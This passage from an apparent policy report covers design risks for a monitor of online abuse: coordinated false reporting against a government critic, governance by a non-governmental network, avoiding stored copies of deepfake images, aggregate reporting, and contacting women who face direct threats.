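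Operators can also exploit reporting systems. The ChatGPT user behind the Takaichi plan claimed that colleagues had provoked Hui Bo, who criticizes the Chinese government on X, into angry replies and then filed thousands of complaints against him. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted his account by late November 2025. A monitor that counted user reports as evidence of abuse could mistake the victim of such a campaign for an abuser.

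One way to reduce these risks is to keep governments out of the monitor's daily operation. In 2025, Schroeder and colleagues proposed a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would share narrowly defined, privacy-preserving data and publish verified reports of incidents. The network would still need money and access to platform data, and governments and companies could use either to put pressure on it.

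Monitoring can also harm the women it covers. A monitor that stores fake sexual images creates another copy that someone could leak. Shultz avoided this by collecting search results without downloading or storing the images, and any monitor could do the same. Naming the victims would lead more people to look for the material, which can stay easy to find for a long time. Shultz found 47 records from one deepfake website in Google's results more than a month after the authorities had seized the site. Reports should therefore give totals for groups large enough that readers can't identify anyone.

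A monitor gathering data for a country forecast will also come across direct threats to individual women. To avoid using their abuse as data without helping them, the team would need to decide in advance who contacts these women and how quickly, and to employ people who can do it in their languages.
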